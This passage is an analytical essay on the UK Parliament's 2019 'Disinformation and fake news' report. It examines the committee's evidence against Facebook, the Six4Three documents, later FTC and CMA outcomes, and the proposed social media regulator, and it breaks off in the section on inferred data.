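# The UK Parliament's 2019 report on disinformation and Facebook's "digital gangsters"

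## The inquiry and how it gathered its evidence

*Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019) is the final report of an inquiry that the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee of the UK House of Commons began in September 2017. The committee, under its Conservative chair Damian Collins, published it on 18 February 2019 as its eighth report of the 2017–19 session. The report has 317 paragraphs and 51 conclusions and recommendations, on subjects including online harms, political advertising, foreign influence in elections and digital literacy. Its harshest passages concern Facebook. In paragraph 136 the committee concluded that the company had "intentionally and knowingly" violated data privacy and competition law, and in paragraph 139 it wrote that companies like Facebook should not be free to behave like "digital gangsters". The committee wanted a compulsory code of ethics for social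 media, an independent regulator to enforce it, and a levy on technology companies to fund the regulator.

### What a select committee can and cannot do

The DCMS Committee is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the spending, administration and policy of a government department. In February 2019 it had eleven members: five Conservatives, five Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party. According to the formal minutes printed with the report, six of them were present on 13 February when the committee agreed the text: Collins, one other Conservative and four Labour MPs. The minutes show that none of the six forced a vote, but not what the five absent members thought of the wording.

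Such a committee can order people to give evidence and hand over papers, and can make recommendations, but it cannot convict, fine or legislate. When it wrote that Facebook had broken the law, it gave the opinion of MPs who had read documents and questioned witnesses. Its proceedings had no charge under a named statute, no judge to apply a standard of proof and no route of appeal. Directly after the accusation in paragraph 136, the committee asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, to investigate Facebook's platform. Three paragraphs later, it asked the Competition and Markets Authority to find out whether Facebook had engaged in anti-competitive practices, which suggests that the answer was not already evident.

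A committee's power to order evidence is weaker than it sounds. Andrew Kennon, the Commons' Clerk of Committees from 2011 to 2016, described the process during the inquiry in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018). A committee starts with informal requests, then makes a formal order, and finally reports a refusal to the House as a possible contempt. The House last fined anyone for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880, and Kennon thought that only new legislation could revive those penalties. A committee also cannot serve an order on someone outside the United Kingdom.

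The committee ran into these limits with Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. He ignored an invitation and then an order to give oral evidence. On 7 June 2018, according to the Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), the House told him to promise by 11 June to appear before the committee, but he did not comply. The Committee of Privileges, which considers contempts, found him in contempt, but as The Herald reported, it ruled out recommending prison and doubted whether the House could enforce its powers. In May 2021 the same committee proposed making it a criminal offence to defy such orders, according to the Hansard Society post *Will they come when you do call for them?*.

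### From "fake news" to Cambridge Analytica

The inquiry began with a wider subject. Its first witnesses, in December 2017, were academics and Spanish journalists and policy analysts. Advertisers followed in January, then executives of Google, Facebook and Twitter on 8 February 2018. The DCMS Committee first called the inquiry "fake news" and later renamed it "disinformation and 'fake news'". It explained in paragraph 2 that people had come to use "fake news" for anything they disliked or disagreed with, citing Donald Trump's attacks on the press. A regulator cannot use a term that covers both fabricated stories and unwelcome true ones. The government accepted the point and supplied the definitions that the committee quotes in paragraph 12. Disinformation is false or manipulated information that someone deliberately creates and shares to deceive, whether to cause harm or for political, personal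 or financial gain. Misinformation is false information that someone shares inadvertently. The same false post can therefore be disinformation when its author shares it and misinformation when someone else passes it on in good faith.

Facebook moved to the centre of the inquiry in March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. The scandal began with a quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife", owned by GSR, a company that the Cambridge University researcher Aleksandr Kogan had founded with Joseph Chancellor. Apps request data from Facebook through an application programming interface (API). Under the first version of that API, which Facebook began to replace in April 2014, an app could collect information about the people who installed it and about their friends, most of whom did not know it existed. Setting a profile to "Friends Only" did not keep the information from apps that the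 user's friends used. GSR sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a firm in the SCL group that worked on political campaigns. The Guardian had reported the harvesting in December 2015, more than two years before the public outcry. In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most that the law in force at the time of the events allowed, and Facebook appealed.

The committee had already questioned Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, on 27 February, a few weeks before the scandal broke, and it recalled him in June. Between those hearings it heard from Christopher Wylie, who spoke about how Facebook's app collected data on Android phones, then Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica director, and Kogan. On 26 April it asked Facebook's chief technical officer, Mike Schroepfer, more than 400 questions.

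The DCMS Committee published an interim report on 29 July 2018. Its contents page had 13,646 unique views on Parliament's website, compared with an average of about 650. The government replied on 23 October. In paragraph 5 of the final report, the committee complained that the government had not substantively answered several recommendations, and asked for something "more comprehensive, practical, and constructive" next time. For example, the government had not responded at all to the proposal for a new legal category of technology company that is neither "platform" nor "publisher". The final report therefore repeats many of the unanswered recommendations.

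The committee held 23 oral evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses, asked over 4,350 questions and received more than 170 written submissions. Its most serious charges against Facebook, however, rely heavily on a set of papers that no witness volunteered.

### How the committee obtained the Six4Three documents

Six4Three was a small American software company. The Columbia Journalism Review described its app, Pikinis, as letting people search their friends' photographs for swimwear pictures. When Facebook withdrew developers' access to the friends' data that the app needed, Six4Three sued in the Superior Court of San Mateo County, California, in April 2015. Facebook had to produce internal emails and strategy papers for the case, and the court barred their disclosure under a protective order.

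Six4Three's *Plaintiff's Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018) gives the fullest account of how the documents reached London. Lawyers wrote it to explain a breach of the seal to the judge, and they had an interest in showing their client as frightened and themselves as blameless. But much of it rests on dated letters and emails, so the sequence of events is more reliable than the descriptions of anyone's state of mind.

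By that account, Ted Kramer, the company's founder, had met the Guardian reporter Carole Cadwalladr in May and August 2018, and she offered to raise the case with Collins. On 3 November Collins asked Kramer for documents. Kramer replied that they were under a protective order, and on 12 November he refused a further request from the committee's clerk. He then told Cadwalladr about a coming business trip to London, including the name of the hotel. The trip brought him within reach of a parliamentary order.

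The committee's first order arrived by email on 19 November, the day Kramer landed, with a deadline of 5pm the next day. It required unredacted copies of Six4Three's response to a Facebook motion to strike the lawsuit, and related documents and notes. Six4Three's lawyers told the committee that Kramer could not comply, and Kramer let the deadline pass. On the morning of 21 November the Serjeant at Arms, the officer who carries out the House's orders, served Kramer at the hotel with a second order, which expired at 11am. Kramer refused again. The committee met at 11am and reported the refusal to the House.

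Kramer then went to Parliament. Press Gazette's *MP leading UK 'fake news' inquiry seizes internal Facebook documents* (2018), which relays the Observer's account, reports that Kramer was escorted there. According to the court filing, Kramer walked in without a lawyer, hoping to talk Collins out of the demand. By the filing's account, Kramer spent two hours in Collins's office, heard that the penalties for contempt could include fines and imprisonment, and panicked. Kramer searched a synchronised folder on a laptop, chose files by name without opening them, copied them onto a USB drive, and gave Collins the drive. The next day the committee confirmed that it would take no further action.

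Kennon found it inconceivable that any parliamentary official had authority to threaten Kramer with a fine or prison. Yet according to both the Observer and the court filing, Kramer received such a warning. If so, the committee obtained the papers partly because Kramer feared penalties that the House had not used for well over a century. In paragraph 79, the DCMS Committee calls the step "unusual, but lawful" and writes that Kramer complied to avoid the risk of contempt. It leaves out the two refusals, although the title of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *6th Special Report* (2018), published on the day of the handover, mentions Kramer's failure to comply.

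At a hearing on 30 November, the Californian judge, V. Raymond Swope, told Kramer and the lawyers that what had happened was "unconscionable" and ordered Kramer to surrender the laptop for forensic examination, according to Fortune's *Six4Three Exec Ordered to Surrender Laptop After Facebook Leak* (2018). In Britain the committee was protected from legal challenge because the courts do not question proceedings in Parliament. Kennon doubted that the episode made a good precedent, and pointed out that the committee could not have sought the papers if the same lawsuit had been live in England, because the House does not allow itself to consider cases awaiting judgment in British courts.

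Collins defended the seizure by saying that Facebook had not answered the committee's questions about who knew what about Cambridge Analytica, and when. Press Gazette reported that Facebook asked for the papers back, but the committee published about 250 pages on 5 December 2018 and a further selection with the final report. The papers contain emails in which Facebook staff, including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, discuss which apps should have access to users' data and on what terms.

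How these papers were selected affects every conclusion the committee drew from them. Six4Three's side had gathered them to win a lawsuit, Kramer picked files by their names, and the committee then chose what to print, which in December was only "a small proportion" of what it held. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) called the set "cherrypicked" and said it "tells only one side of the story". Facebook did not deny that the emails were real. Within four hours of the December publication, Zuckerberg wrote in a post that they were internal Facebook emails and showed only part of the company's discussions. The emails are good evidence of what particular people wrote on particular days, but weaker evidence of what Facebook finally decided, because a later message that dropped or changed a proposal may lie outside the selection. Facebook was well placed to supply such messages.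 But when Collins raised one of the emails at a hearing on 27 November, Richard Allan, Facebook's vice president of policy solutions, declined to discuss the documents and cited the Californian court order.

### The International Grand Committee and Zuckerberg's refusals

That hearing was the first meeting of what the committee called an "International Grand Committee". It brought together 24 elected representatives from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, including the 11 members of the DCMS Committee. The name has no standing in British or international law, and the group could not compel anyone, but it let parliaments that Facebook might have ignored individually question it together. The members took evidence for seven hours from Allan, from the UK Information Commissioner and from Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of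 the US Federal Trade Commission. They also signed a set of principles for regulating technology platforms.

The DCMS Committee wanted to hear from Zuckerberg more than any other witness, and in paragraph 10 of its report it counts three refusals. An empty seat marked his absence, according to a Guardian report among press cuttings held by the Danish parliament, the Folketing. The inquiry's publications list, UK Parliament's *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, includes letters to Zuckerberg about oral evidence, dated 31 October, 7 November and 19 November 2018, the last from the Grand Committee. Rebecca Stimson of Facebook sent the replies of 2 and 12 November.

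In paragraph 29 the committee wrote that Zuckerberg had "shown contempt" towards the UK Parliament and the Grand Committee by not appearing to answer in person. It used the word in its everyday sense. A formal contempt needs a decision of the House, as in the Cummings case, and Zuckerberg had received invitations, which he was free to decline. The committee argued that foreign nationals commonly give evidence to select committees, and named Rupert Murdoch, who appeared in July 2011 during the phone-hacking inquiry. But Murdoch had British businesses to protect, and Kennon thought he complied for that reason. A few months before Murdoch appeared, Irene Rosenfeld, the American head of Kraft Foods, had refused to give evidence after Kraft's takeover of Cadbury, and the House could do nothing about it.

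In paragraph 30, the committee also complained that the people Facebook sent in Zuckerberg's place had not been properly briefed on crucial issues, could not or would not answer many questions, and promised follow-up letters that failed to fill the gaps. The transcripts record the unanswered questions. The committee inferred that this was a deliberate strategy and said it had "no doubt" about it.

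## The case that Facebook broke data and competition law

The central question was whether Facebook had kept its promises about users' data. At the hearing of 27 November 2018, Richard Allan answered for the company that its privacy controls amounted to consent. The accusation in paragraph 136 depends on whether that defence is valid and on what the Six4Three emails add to it.

### The FTC order and the argument over consent

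In November 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, brought a complaint against Facebook. According to paragraph 66 of the DCMS Committee's report, the FTC alleged that Facebook had let outside apps reach nearly all of a user's personal data while telling users that apps would get only what they needed to run. It also alleged that Facebook's "Verified Apps" label certified nothing, that Facebook made friends lists public without warning, and that photographs stayed accessible after users deleted their accounts. Facebook settled, agreeing to obtain users' consent before sharing their data with third parties, set up a privacy programme, and have independent audits every two years for 20 years.

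Apps nevertheless kept collecting data about their users' friends until Facebook began replacing the first version of its API in 2014. When MPs asked how that fitted with the settlement, Allan replied that the FTC had objected to access without consent, and that Facebook was "confident that the controls we implemented constituted consent and permission". He conceded that others would contest this. He also said that Zuckerberg and "all of us" knew the access had continued (quoted in paragraph 69 of the committee's report).

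The dispute is about whose consent counts, because someone who installed a quiz app gave it permission but their friends did nothing. Allan did not specify which controls he meant, but his argument seems to depend on counting a friend's failure to change a setting as agreement. Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on the FTC's investigation in 2010 and 2011, rejected the argument. He told the committee that until 2012 the privacy settings did not apply to apps, and that after Facebook extended them to apps, certain favoured apps could still get round them. He believed Facebook was in breach of the order.

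Soltani had inside knowledge of the case, but he was not a detached witness. A footnote to paragraph 7 thanks him for advising on the report's paragraphs about the FTC, so the committee assessed Allan's evidence with help from the man who had contradicted it. The report also overstates its case in places. Paragraph 76 states that the FTC's complaint "ruled against" Facebook, although a complaint is an accusation and this one ended in a settlement. The same paragraph concludes that the Cambridge Analytica scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with the settlement. That is plausible if the order required each friend's own consent, which Allan disputed.

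### Whitelisting

Facebook used what it called whitelists to let favoured apps keep access to data it had withdrawn from others. The Six4Three documents include examples of this. Netflix wrote in February 2015 that it would be "whitelisted for getting all friends, not just connected friends". In March Facebook told the taxi app Lyft that it had access to all "Mutual Friends", and offered Airbnb a "Hashed Friends API", which Airbnb could use for ranking if it signed an agreement. According to paragraph 84, participants in a November 2013 email discussion put the number of whitelisted apps at 5,200.

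That figure dates from five months before Facebook launched the new API, so it cannot be a count of apps that kept friends' data after the change. The standard agreement quoted in paragraph 85 covered private APIs for photo uploads, messaging and staying logged in, among other things, so an app could be on a whitelist without receiving friends' data. Of the three companies that the committee picked out, only Netflix clearly had the "full access" that paragraph 81 attributes to whitelisted companies in general.

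The committee also wrote that every whitelisted company used the standard agreement. Eight paragraphs later, it prints an August 2013 email in which a Facebook employee reports that the Royal Bank of Canada, already on a whitelist, had not signed one, and asks whether it should have. The email undercuts the committee's claim but does little to help Facebook, which was under an order to obtain consent and was granting special access to data when its staff did not know what paperwork they needed. In September 2013, staff were still discussing how to review the access already granted.

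The most important question for the FTC order is whether users had consented to whitelisting, which the DCMS Committee wrote in paragraph 81 was "not fully clear". That makes it hard to justify the committee's conclusion 55 paragraphs later that Facebook knowingly broke the law, at least without further evidence about what users saw and agreed to.

### What Facebook wanted in return for data

The Royal Bank of Canada emails also link the bank's whitelisting to advertising. Before dealing with the whitelisting, one employee asked: "Is there budget tied specifically to this integration? How much?" The answer was that the bank planned what might be one of the biggest "Neko" campaigns yet seen in Canada. Neko was Facebook's internal name for adverts that prompt people to install a mobile app.

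Zuckerberg had already proposed such a link in an email of 7 October 2012, which the committee prints in paragraph 97. He suggested that logging in with Facebook and sending content to it should be free, but that reading data from it, including data about friends, should cost developers "on the order of $0.10/user each year". Any other revenue a developer brought Facebook would count towards the fee. At $0.10 a user, an app with 2.5 million users would owe $250,000 a year. If each dollar spent on adverts earned a dollar of credit, the developer could cover the fee by buying $250,000 of adverts, or buy $100,000 of adverts and pay the remaining $150,000 directly.

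On 27 October, Zuckerberg wrote to his colleague Sam Lessin that it was not at all clear they had a model that would bring in the revenue they wanted. In the same email he played down the risk of data leaks. He thought Facebook leaked information to developers, but could not think of a case where the data had then passed from one developer to another and caused "a real issue for us". GSR's sale of data to Cambridge Analytica later became such a case.

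By 19 November Zuckerberg had moved away from the per-user fee. In a long email to senior executives he favoured "full reciprocity and access to app friends for no charge". App friends were a user's friends who also used the app. Reciprocity meant that an app taking data from Facebook had to give its users a prominent way to share their content back to Facebook. An app that took data about the music people listened to, for instance, had to let them publish the same kind of data on Facebook. Zuckerberg reasoned that helping developers build social apps "may be good for the world but it's not good for us" if Facebook got no content in return. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that she liked the idea.

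This email is weaker evidence of a paid trade in data than the October one. Zuckerberg presented his view as a leaning, not a final decision, but he still expected heavy users of the API either to pay or to accept a limit on their requests. The committee seems to have misread his phrase "pulling non-app friends out of friends.get". Apps used the friends.get request to fetch a list of friends. In paragraph 105, the committee takes the phrase to mean giving developers priority access to people who had not granted permission. The more natural reading is that Zuckerberg wanted to remove those people from the list, which would have protected them. This reading also fits his October remark about "locking down" friends' data, and the complaint in the Royal Bank of Canada emails that the bank's messaging feature would be far less useful without non-app friends.

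An email of 18 September 2013 also linked data access to spending. Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, who dealt with developers, was preparing slides for an internal talk. His key points were to find apps with which Facebook did not want to share data, to revoke the permissions of those that bought no Neko adverts, and to tell the rest that they had to spend "$250k a year to maintain access to the data". For an app with 2.5 million users, that matches Zuckerberg's ten cents per user. For one with 250,000 users, it comes to a dollar each. Paragraph 100 presents the email as proof that the link between revenue and access was by then "set in stone". The email shows that an employee responsible for the matter planned to impose such a condition, but not that Facebook communicated it to any developer or that anyone paid.

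In 2015 Facebook was prepared to accept a trademark instead of cash in return for API access. It wanted to call a photo-sharing app "Moments", a name that the dating app Tinder had already protected. Emails from that March cover both the name and two new APIs that would let Tinder keep operating as before. Papamiltiadis told Tinder that Facebook had delivered value "far greater than this trademark".

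In paragraph 134 the DCMS Committee concluded that "data transfer for value" was Facebook's business model, and that Zuckerberg's statement "we've never sold anyone's data" was "simply untrue". Whether it was untrue depends on what selling means. If it means handing over a set of data for a fee, the emails in the report do not refute him, because none of them records Facebook doing so. Advertisers who pay to reach a certain kind of user do not receive that user's details either. But a developer who has to buy $250,000 of adverts to keep its data is paying for the data. Zuckerberg had considered an explicit price, and his staff later planned a disguised one. It would have been fair to call his statement "misleading", but to call it "simply untrue" the Committee needed proof that the plan of September 2013 took effect.

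### Onavo, Vine and Facebook's reply

Facebook also gathered data from people's phones. In February 2015 an employee warned colleagues that an update to the Android app, which would upload users' call and text history, was "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective". The committee says in paragraph 109 that the logging happened without people's permission, but the email mentions both an Android permission request and a separate choice to opt in. The committee's criticism in paragraph 107, that Facebook planned to make the feature hard to notice, is stronger.

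Facebook also used Onavo, an Israeli firm it bought in 2013, to collect data on its competitors. Onavo's app routed a phone's internet traffic through a private connection, and Facebook promoted it as a way "to keep you and your data safe". Facebook also used the app to learn which other apps people had on their phones and how often they used them. An April 2013 presentation reproduced in the report uses Onavo's figures to compare services such as Vine, Twitter, Path and Tumblr. The App Store description disclosed the data collection, but behind a "Read More" button. Apple removed the app in August 2018 for breaking its rules. In January 2019 it also blocked a "Facebook Research" app, through which Facebook had paid people aged between 13 and 25 up to $20 a month in gift cards for data on their phone and web activity.

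According to paragraph 111, Facebook could use this knowledge to decide which rivals to buy and which to shut down. Companies routinely study their competitors, though, and the report prints no email linking a particular purchase or cut-off to an Onavo chart. It does document Facebook's decision to restrict Vine, an app for six-second videos that Twitter launched on 24 January 2013. People could use Facebook to find friends on Vine. On launch day Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, proposed shutting down the app's access to the friends API unless anyone objected, and said a press response was ready. Zuckerberg answered, "Yup, go for it." Later that year Instagram, which Facebook owned, introduced its own videos.

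The emails about Vine are the clearest evidence in the report that Facebook used access to data against a competitor. They do not support the claim in paragraph 116 that such treatment "inevitably" led to the failure of the businesses affected. Twitter did not announce Vine's closure until October 2016, and Vine's inability to attract more users was only part of the reason.

Zuckerberg gave Facebook's reply in a post on 5 December 2018. He wrote that some developers had built "shady apps that abused people's data", that Facebook had changed its platform in 2014 to stop them, and that some of those who lost access had then sued. This explains the general restriction on friends' data and Six4Three's anger about it well, but it doesn't explain why Vine lost access more than a year before the change was announced, or why Facebook granted exemptions. It also fits poorly with another email in the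 February selection, which shows that when staff sorted over 40,000 apps into categories, Lessin wanted to remove access from all lifestyle apps "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them".

In paragraph 135, the committee condemns Facebook both for giving some developers data against users' wishes and for "starving" others, such as Six4Three, of the same data. But if users' friends had never agreed to share their photographs with Pikinis, cutting it off was good for their privacy. The two complaints are consistent only if the committee is objecting to how Facebook chose between apps, citing privacy to refuse some while letting others buy or bargain for access. The emails support that narrower charge.

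### The accusation and the headlines

The committee goes further in paragraph 136, finding that Facebook "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws". It does not name a statute or say which country's law it means. The conduct took place largely in the United States, but the committee wanted British and Irish regulators to act. Paragraph 135 is more precise about data, identifying the FTC settlement as the obligation that Facebook broke. The report has nothing comparable on competition. A case against a dominant company normally has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and has abused its position. The committee had emails about motive, but did not work through those steps.

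In paragraph 132 the committee names one law, the US Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. It recalls asking Allan whether Facebook might violate the act by conspiring to damage other businesses. Allan disagreed, and described his colleagues as people "who want to build a successful business". The committee then explains that Congress aimed the act at organised crime, but that the act also allows civil claims in business cases. The committee draws no conclusion about whether Facebook had broken the law.

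The phrase that made the report famous comes seven paragraphs later. The DCMS Committee wrote that companies such as Facebook "should not be allowed to behave like 'digital gangsters' in the online world" and should not consider themselves "ahead of and beyond the law". As worded, this is a warning about what the law should permit. The Guardian's headline was "Facebook labelled 'digital gangsters' by report on fake news", and the American broadcaster NPR's was "Facebook Has Behaved Like 'Digital Gangsters,' U.K. Parliament Report Says". Both turned a sentence about regulation into a verdict on conduct, though neither was a wild distortion, since three paragraphs earlier the committee had accused the company of deliberate lawbreaking. Readers who saw only the headline would not have known that the "digital gangsters" paragraph leaves the competition question to the Competition and Markets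 Authority (CMA).

### What regulators and courts later decided

The charge that Facebook broke data law fared better than the charge that it broke competition law. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for not being open with users about the harvesting of their data and for failing to keep the data secure. Facebook appealed on the ground that the ICO had found no evidence that UK users' data had reached anyone else. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, answered that the offence was letting apps take people's information without their informed consent. In October 2019 Facebook dropped the appeal and paid the fine without admitting liability, so no tribunal ruled on the argument. The fine was trivial for a company that made $6.9 billion in profit in the last quarter of 2018.

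In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle a complaint that it had violated the earlier order by deceiving users about their control over their data. The complaint covered friends' data and the access that selected developers kept after Facebook had announced its restrictions. This is close to what the committee had alleged in paragraph 135. But Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and a settlement does not establish what its executives intended. A federal court approved the deal in 2020. Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, has since argued that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

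Britain's CMA published a market study of online platforms and digital advertising in July 2020. It found that Facebook had significant market power in social media and display advertising, which supported the committee's concern about its dominance. But in a market study, the CMA examines how a market works and does not decide whether a company has broken the law.

An American court did consider Facebook's treatment of rival apps. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook for illegally maintaining a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by cutting competitors off from its APIs. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the first complaint because the FTC had not explained how it arrived at its figure of more than 60% for Facebook's market share. He also explained why most of the FTC's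 argument about apps would fail regardless.

Under American law, even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with its rivals, including when its aim is to keep them out. The courts' main reason is that companies would invest less in building something valuable if they then had to share it. A narrow exception comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen. A refusal can be illegal if the monopolist ends an existing and presumably profitable arrangement with a rival, continues to supply others, and gives up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to drive the rival out.

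The Vine claim failed the first part of the test because Facebook had blocked Vine within hours of its launch, so the two had no established dealings. Boasberg called the decision "plainly lawful". Zuckerberg's "Yup, go for it" looks damning in the report, but it did not help the FTC, because wanting to hold back a competitor does not make a refusal unlawful. The FTC had stronger claims involving less famous apps, such as Circle, a local social network. It alleged that Circle had been gaining at least 600,000 users a day before it lost access in December 2013, after which new sign-ups fell almost to zero. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that some of these refusals might have met the test. But all of them dated from 2013, and the FTC was using a power to seek injunctions that covers only current or imminent violations. Facebook had dropped the restrictions in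 December 2018, the month the committee published its first batch of emails.

This ruling assumed the FTC's factual claims were true. It applied only American law, and a British court might have seen the cut-offs differently. Even so, it shows how much paragraph 136 left out by inferring a breach of competition law directly from evidence of motive.

Boasberg let an amended complaint proceed in January 2022, but only over Instagram and WhatsApp. After a trial lasting more than six weeks, he found for Meta in a ruling that Digital Policy Alert dates to 18 November 2025. The public version, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), puts Meta's share of time spent on social media apps at around 30% when TikTok and YouTube are included. Without YouTube, the share was at most 54%, still too low for a monopoly. By then, Americans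 spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends. The FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, and the judge left open whether it had held one in the past, so the ruling does not establish that Facebook competed lawfully between 2012 and 2015.

The FTC gave notice of appeal on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Its main argument, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, is that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not at the time of the trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal. In its answer, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta stresses how little of what users now see comes from friends. In early October the FTC was still pressing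 the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Even if the appeal succeeds, it is unlikely to produce a verdict on the apps that Facebook cut off in 2013, because it is about the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

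## The proposed code of ethics, regulator and levy

The fines and lawsuits over Facebook's use of data all rested on existing law, but the DCMS Committee wanted new law to cover what people post on social media. Margot James, the digital minister, said in February 2019 that platforms had agreed to at least fifteen voluntary codes of practice since 2008, and called the outcome an "absolute indictment" of a system that relied too little on law. The committee set out its alternative in paragraphs 14 and 37 to 52 of its report.

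### What the committee proposed

The scheme began with a new legal category of company, between "platform" and "publisher". Companies in this category would "assume legal liability for content identified as harmful" after users had posted it. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, which then applied in the UK, a company that hosted other people's posts was not liable for an illegal one until it knew about it, and then had to act. A newspaper is liable for what it prints from the start. Emma Goodman, who had contributed to a London School of Economics commission on the same problem, pointed out that the proposal hardly changed when a hosting company became liable. The larger change was that liability would cover harmful content as well as illegal content.

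A Code of Ethics would set out what was and was not acceptable. The committee's model was the Broadcasting Code, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues for television and radio under section 319 of the Communications Act 2003. "Technical experts" would develop the new code, and an independent regulator would oversee it. Companies would have to act on harmful and illegal content that users had reported or that should have been easy for the companies themselves to identify.

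The regulator could demand any relevant information from a company, inspect its algorithms and security systems, and take up complaints from the public. It could also "launch legal proceedings" against companies that failed to meet their obligations, which could lead to large fines. That wording suggests that a court would impose the fines, but the committee didn't say so or suggest a maximum. In paragraph 39, the committee put "technical engineers involved in creating the software" in brackets after "tech companies", without making clear whether an individual programmer could be liable.

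The committee's proposal is less like broadcasting regulation than it appears. Sharon White, Ofcom's chief executive, had told the committee that Parliament sets broad objectives for broadcasting, such as protecting children, and an independent regulator decides how to apply them. The committee also proposed an independent regulator, but did not say that Parliament would define harm first. Collins seems to have wanted Parliament more closely involved. He called for a code "written into law by Parliament" on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's web page *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019).

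### A harmful but lawful post

Suppose someone sincerely claims on Facebook that a herbal tea cures diabetes and that people who drink it can stop taking insulin. The post is misinformation under the definitions the committee had adopted. Writing it is not a crime, but someone who followed its advice could die.

If a user reported a post giving false medical advice, Facebook would have to compare it with the proposed Code of Ethics. The committee did not say whether the code would cover such advice, or how likely or serious an injury would have to be for it to apply. If the code covered the post, Facebook would be responsible for acting once the user had reported it. The committee set no deadline, although it cited a German law that gives companies 24 hours to remove hate speech.

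If Facebook leaves the post up, the user can complain to the regulator. The regulator can ask how many people saw it and whether the news feed algorithm promoted it, then bring proceedings. It isn't clear whether one missed post would be enough for a breach or whether the regulator would have to show that Facebook's whole system for handling reports was inadequate. The committee wrote both that companies should have "relevant systems in place" and that they should be liable for failing to act against the content itself.

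Paragraphs 37 to 40 give users no right to be told that their posts have been reported or to appeal against a removal, and they contain no exemption for satire, journalism or honest disagreement among doctors. They also set no penalty for a company that removes too much. Facebook would therefore risk a large fine for leaving a doubtful post up but not for taking it down, so a cautious company would delete a good deal of lawful speech.

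### The free-expression objection

In *Wider definition of harm can be manipulated to restrict media freedom*, the campaign group Index on Censorship welcomed the committee's demands for transparency but objected that nobody had produced a definition of harmful content that went beyond speech already illegal. The committee had quoted a minister on the difficulty of defining online harms and then passed the task to technical experts. The barrister Zoe McCallum, writing for the media law blog Inforrm (2019), argued that technical experts are no better qualified to write such a code than camera operators are to write the one for broadcasters.

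The committee's evidence that regulation works came from Germany. In paragraph 24 it wrote that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked there as a result of the Network Enforcement Act, and called this "practical evidence that legislation can work". But the Act dealt with speech that was already illegal, so it was a poor precedent for regulating lawful speech. Jodie Ginsberg, Index on Censorship's chief executive, replied that more moderators proved nothing unless more harmful content had disappeared and lawful speech had flourished. The number of moderators shows that Facebook took the law seriously, as Goodman put it, but not that the moderators removed the right things. Index on Censorship also reported mistakes under the law, including the blocking of the satirical magazine *Titanic*'s Twitter account.

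One reasonable reply is that social media companies already remove lawful posts under their own rules and decide which posts millions of people see. As McCallum argued, they have the power of a gatekeeper rather than a writer, so interfering with how they arrange a news feed is much less serious than interfering with journalism. A public code could at least be open to debate and challenge, which a company's private rules often are not.

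That is a good case for regulating what platforms promote, but it doesn't fully justify the committee's scheme, which required companies to remove content. Removing a post restricts speech more than declining to promote it does. "Harmful" would also be hard for even a careful drafter to define. In SCL's *Tackling misinformation and disinformation online*, a litigator recalled a case in which the judgment on the meaning of the disputed words alone ran to 17 pages. Moderators have to make similar decisions without hearing from either side.

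### Who would pay

The committee wanted a levy on technology companies operating in the UK to fund the new regulator and support more work by the ICO. Its model was the Financial Conduct Authority, which charges its operating costs to the banks and other firms it regulates. Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, told the committee that the ICO had enough money for its existing job but that a levy was "worth considering" if its work expanded. McCallum agreed with the committee that the ICO lacked the funds for its work. Some years later, in evidence published by Parliament, John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, described the gap in resources between his office and the big technology companies as "a very real issue".

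In paragraph 51 the committee took the government's planned digital services tax as a sign that the government was open to a levy. The tax, which was to start in April 2020, would take 2% of big technology companies' UK revenues for general public spending. A company with £500 million of taxable revenue would owe £10 million, whatever the regulator cost. A levy, by contrast, would be set to cover the regulator's costs. If the regulator needed £50 million a year and divided the bill in proportion to revenue, a company with a tenth of the industry's revenue would pay £5 million. The committee did not say how it would divide the bill or which companies would be too small to contribute.

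### Inferred data and political adverts

Two smaller proposals dealt with political campaigning. The first concerned inferred data, meaning what a company works out about people from their behaviour, such as how they are likely to vote. Facebook's "lookalike audiences" tool used this kind of analysis to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers or supporters. The committee wrote in paragraph 42 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not protect inferred data, but in the next paragraph it quoted the ICO's view that inferences attached to specific people are personal data and that the law applies to them. McCallum called the proposal a misconception for that reason.

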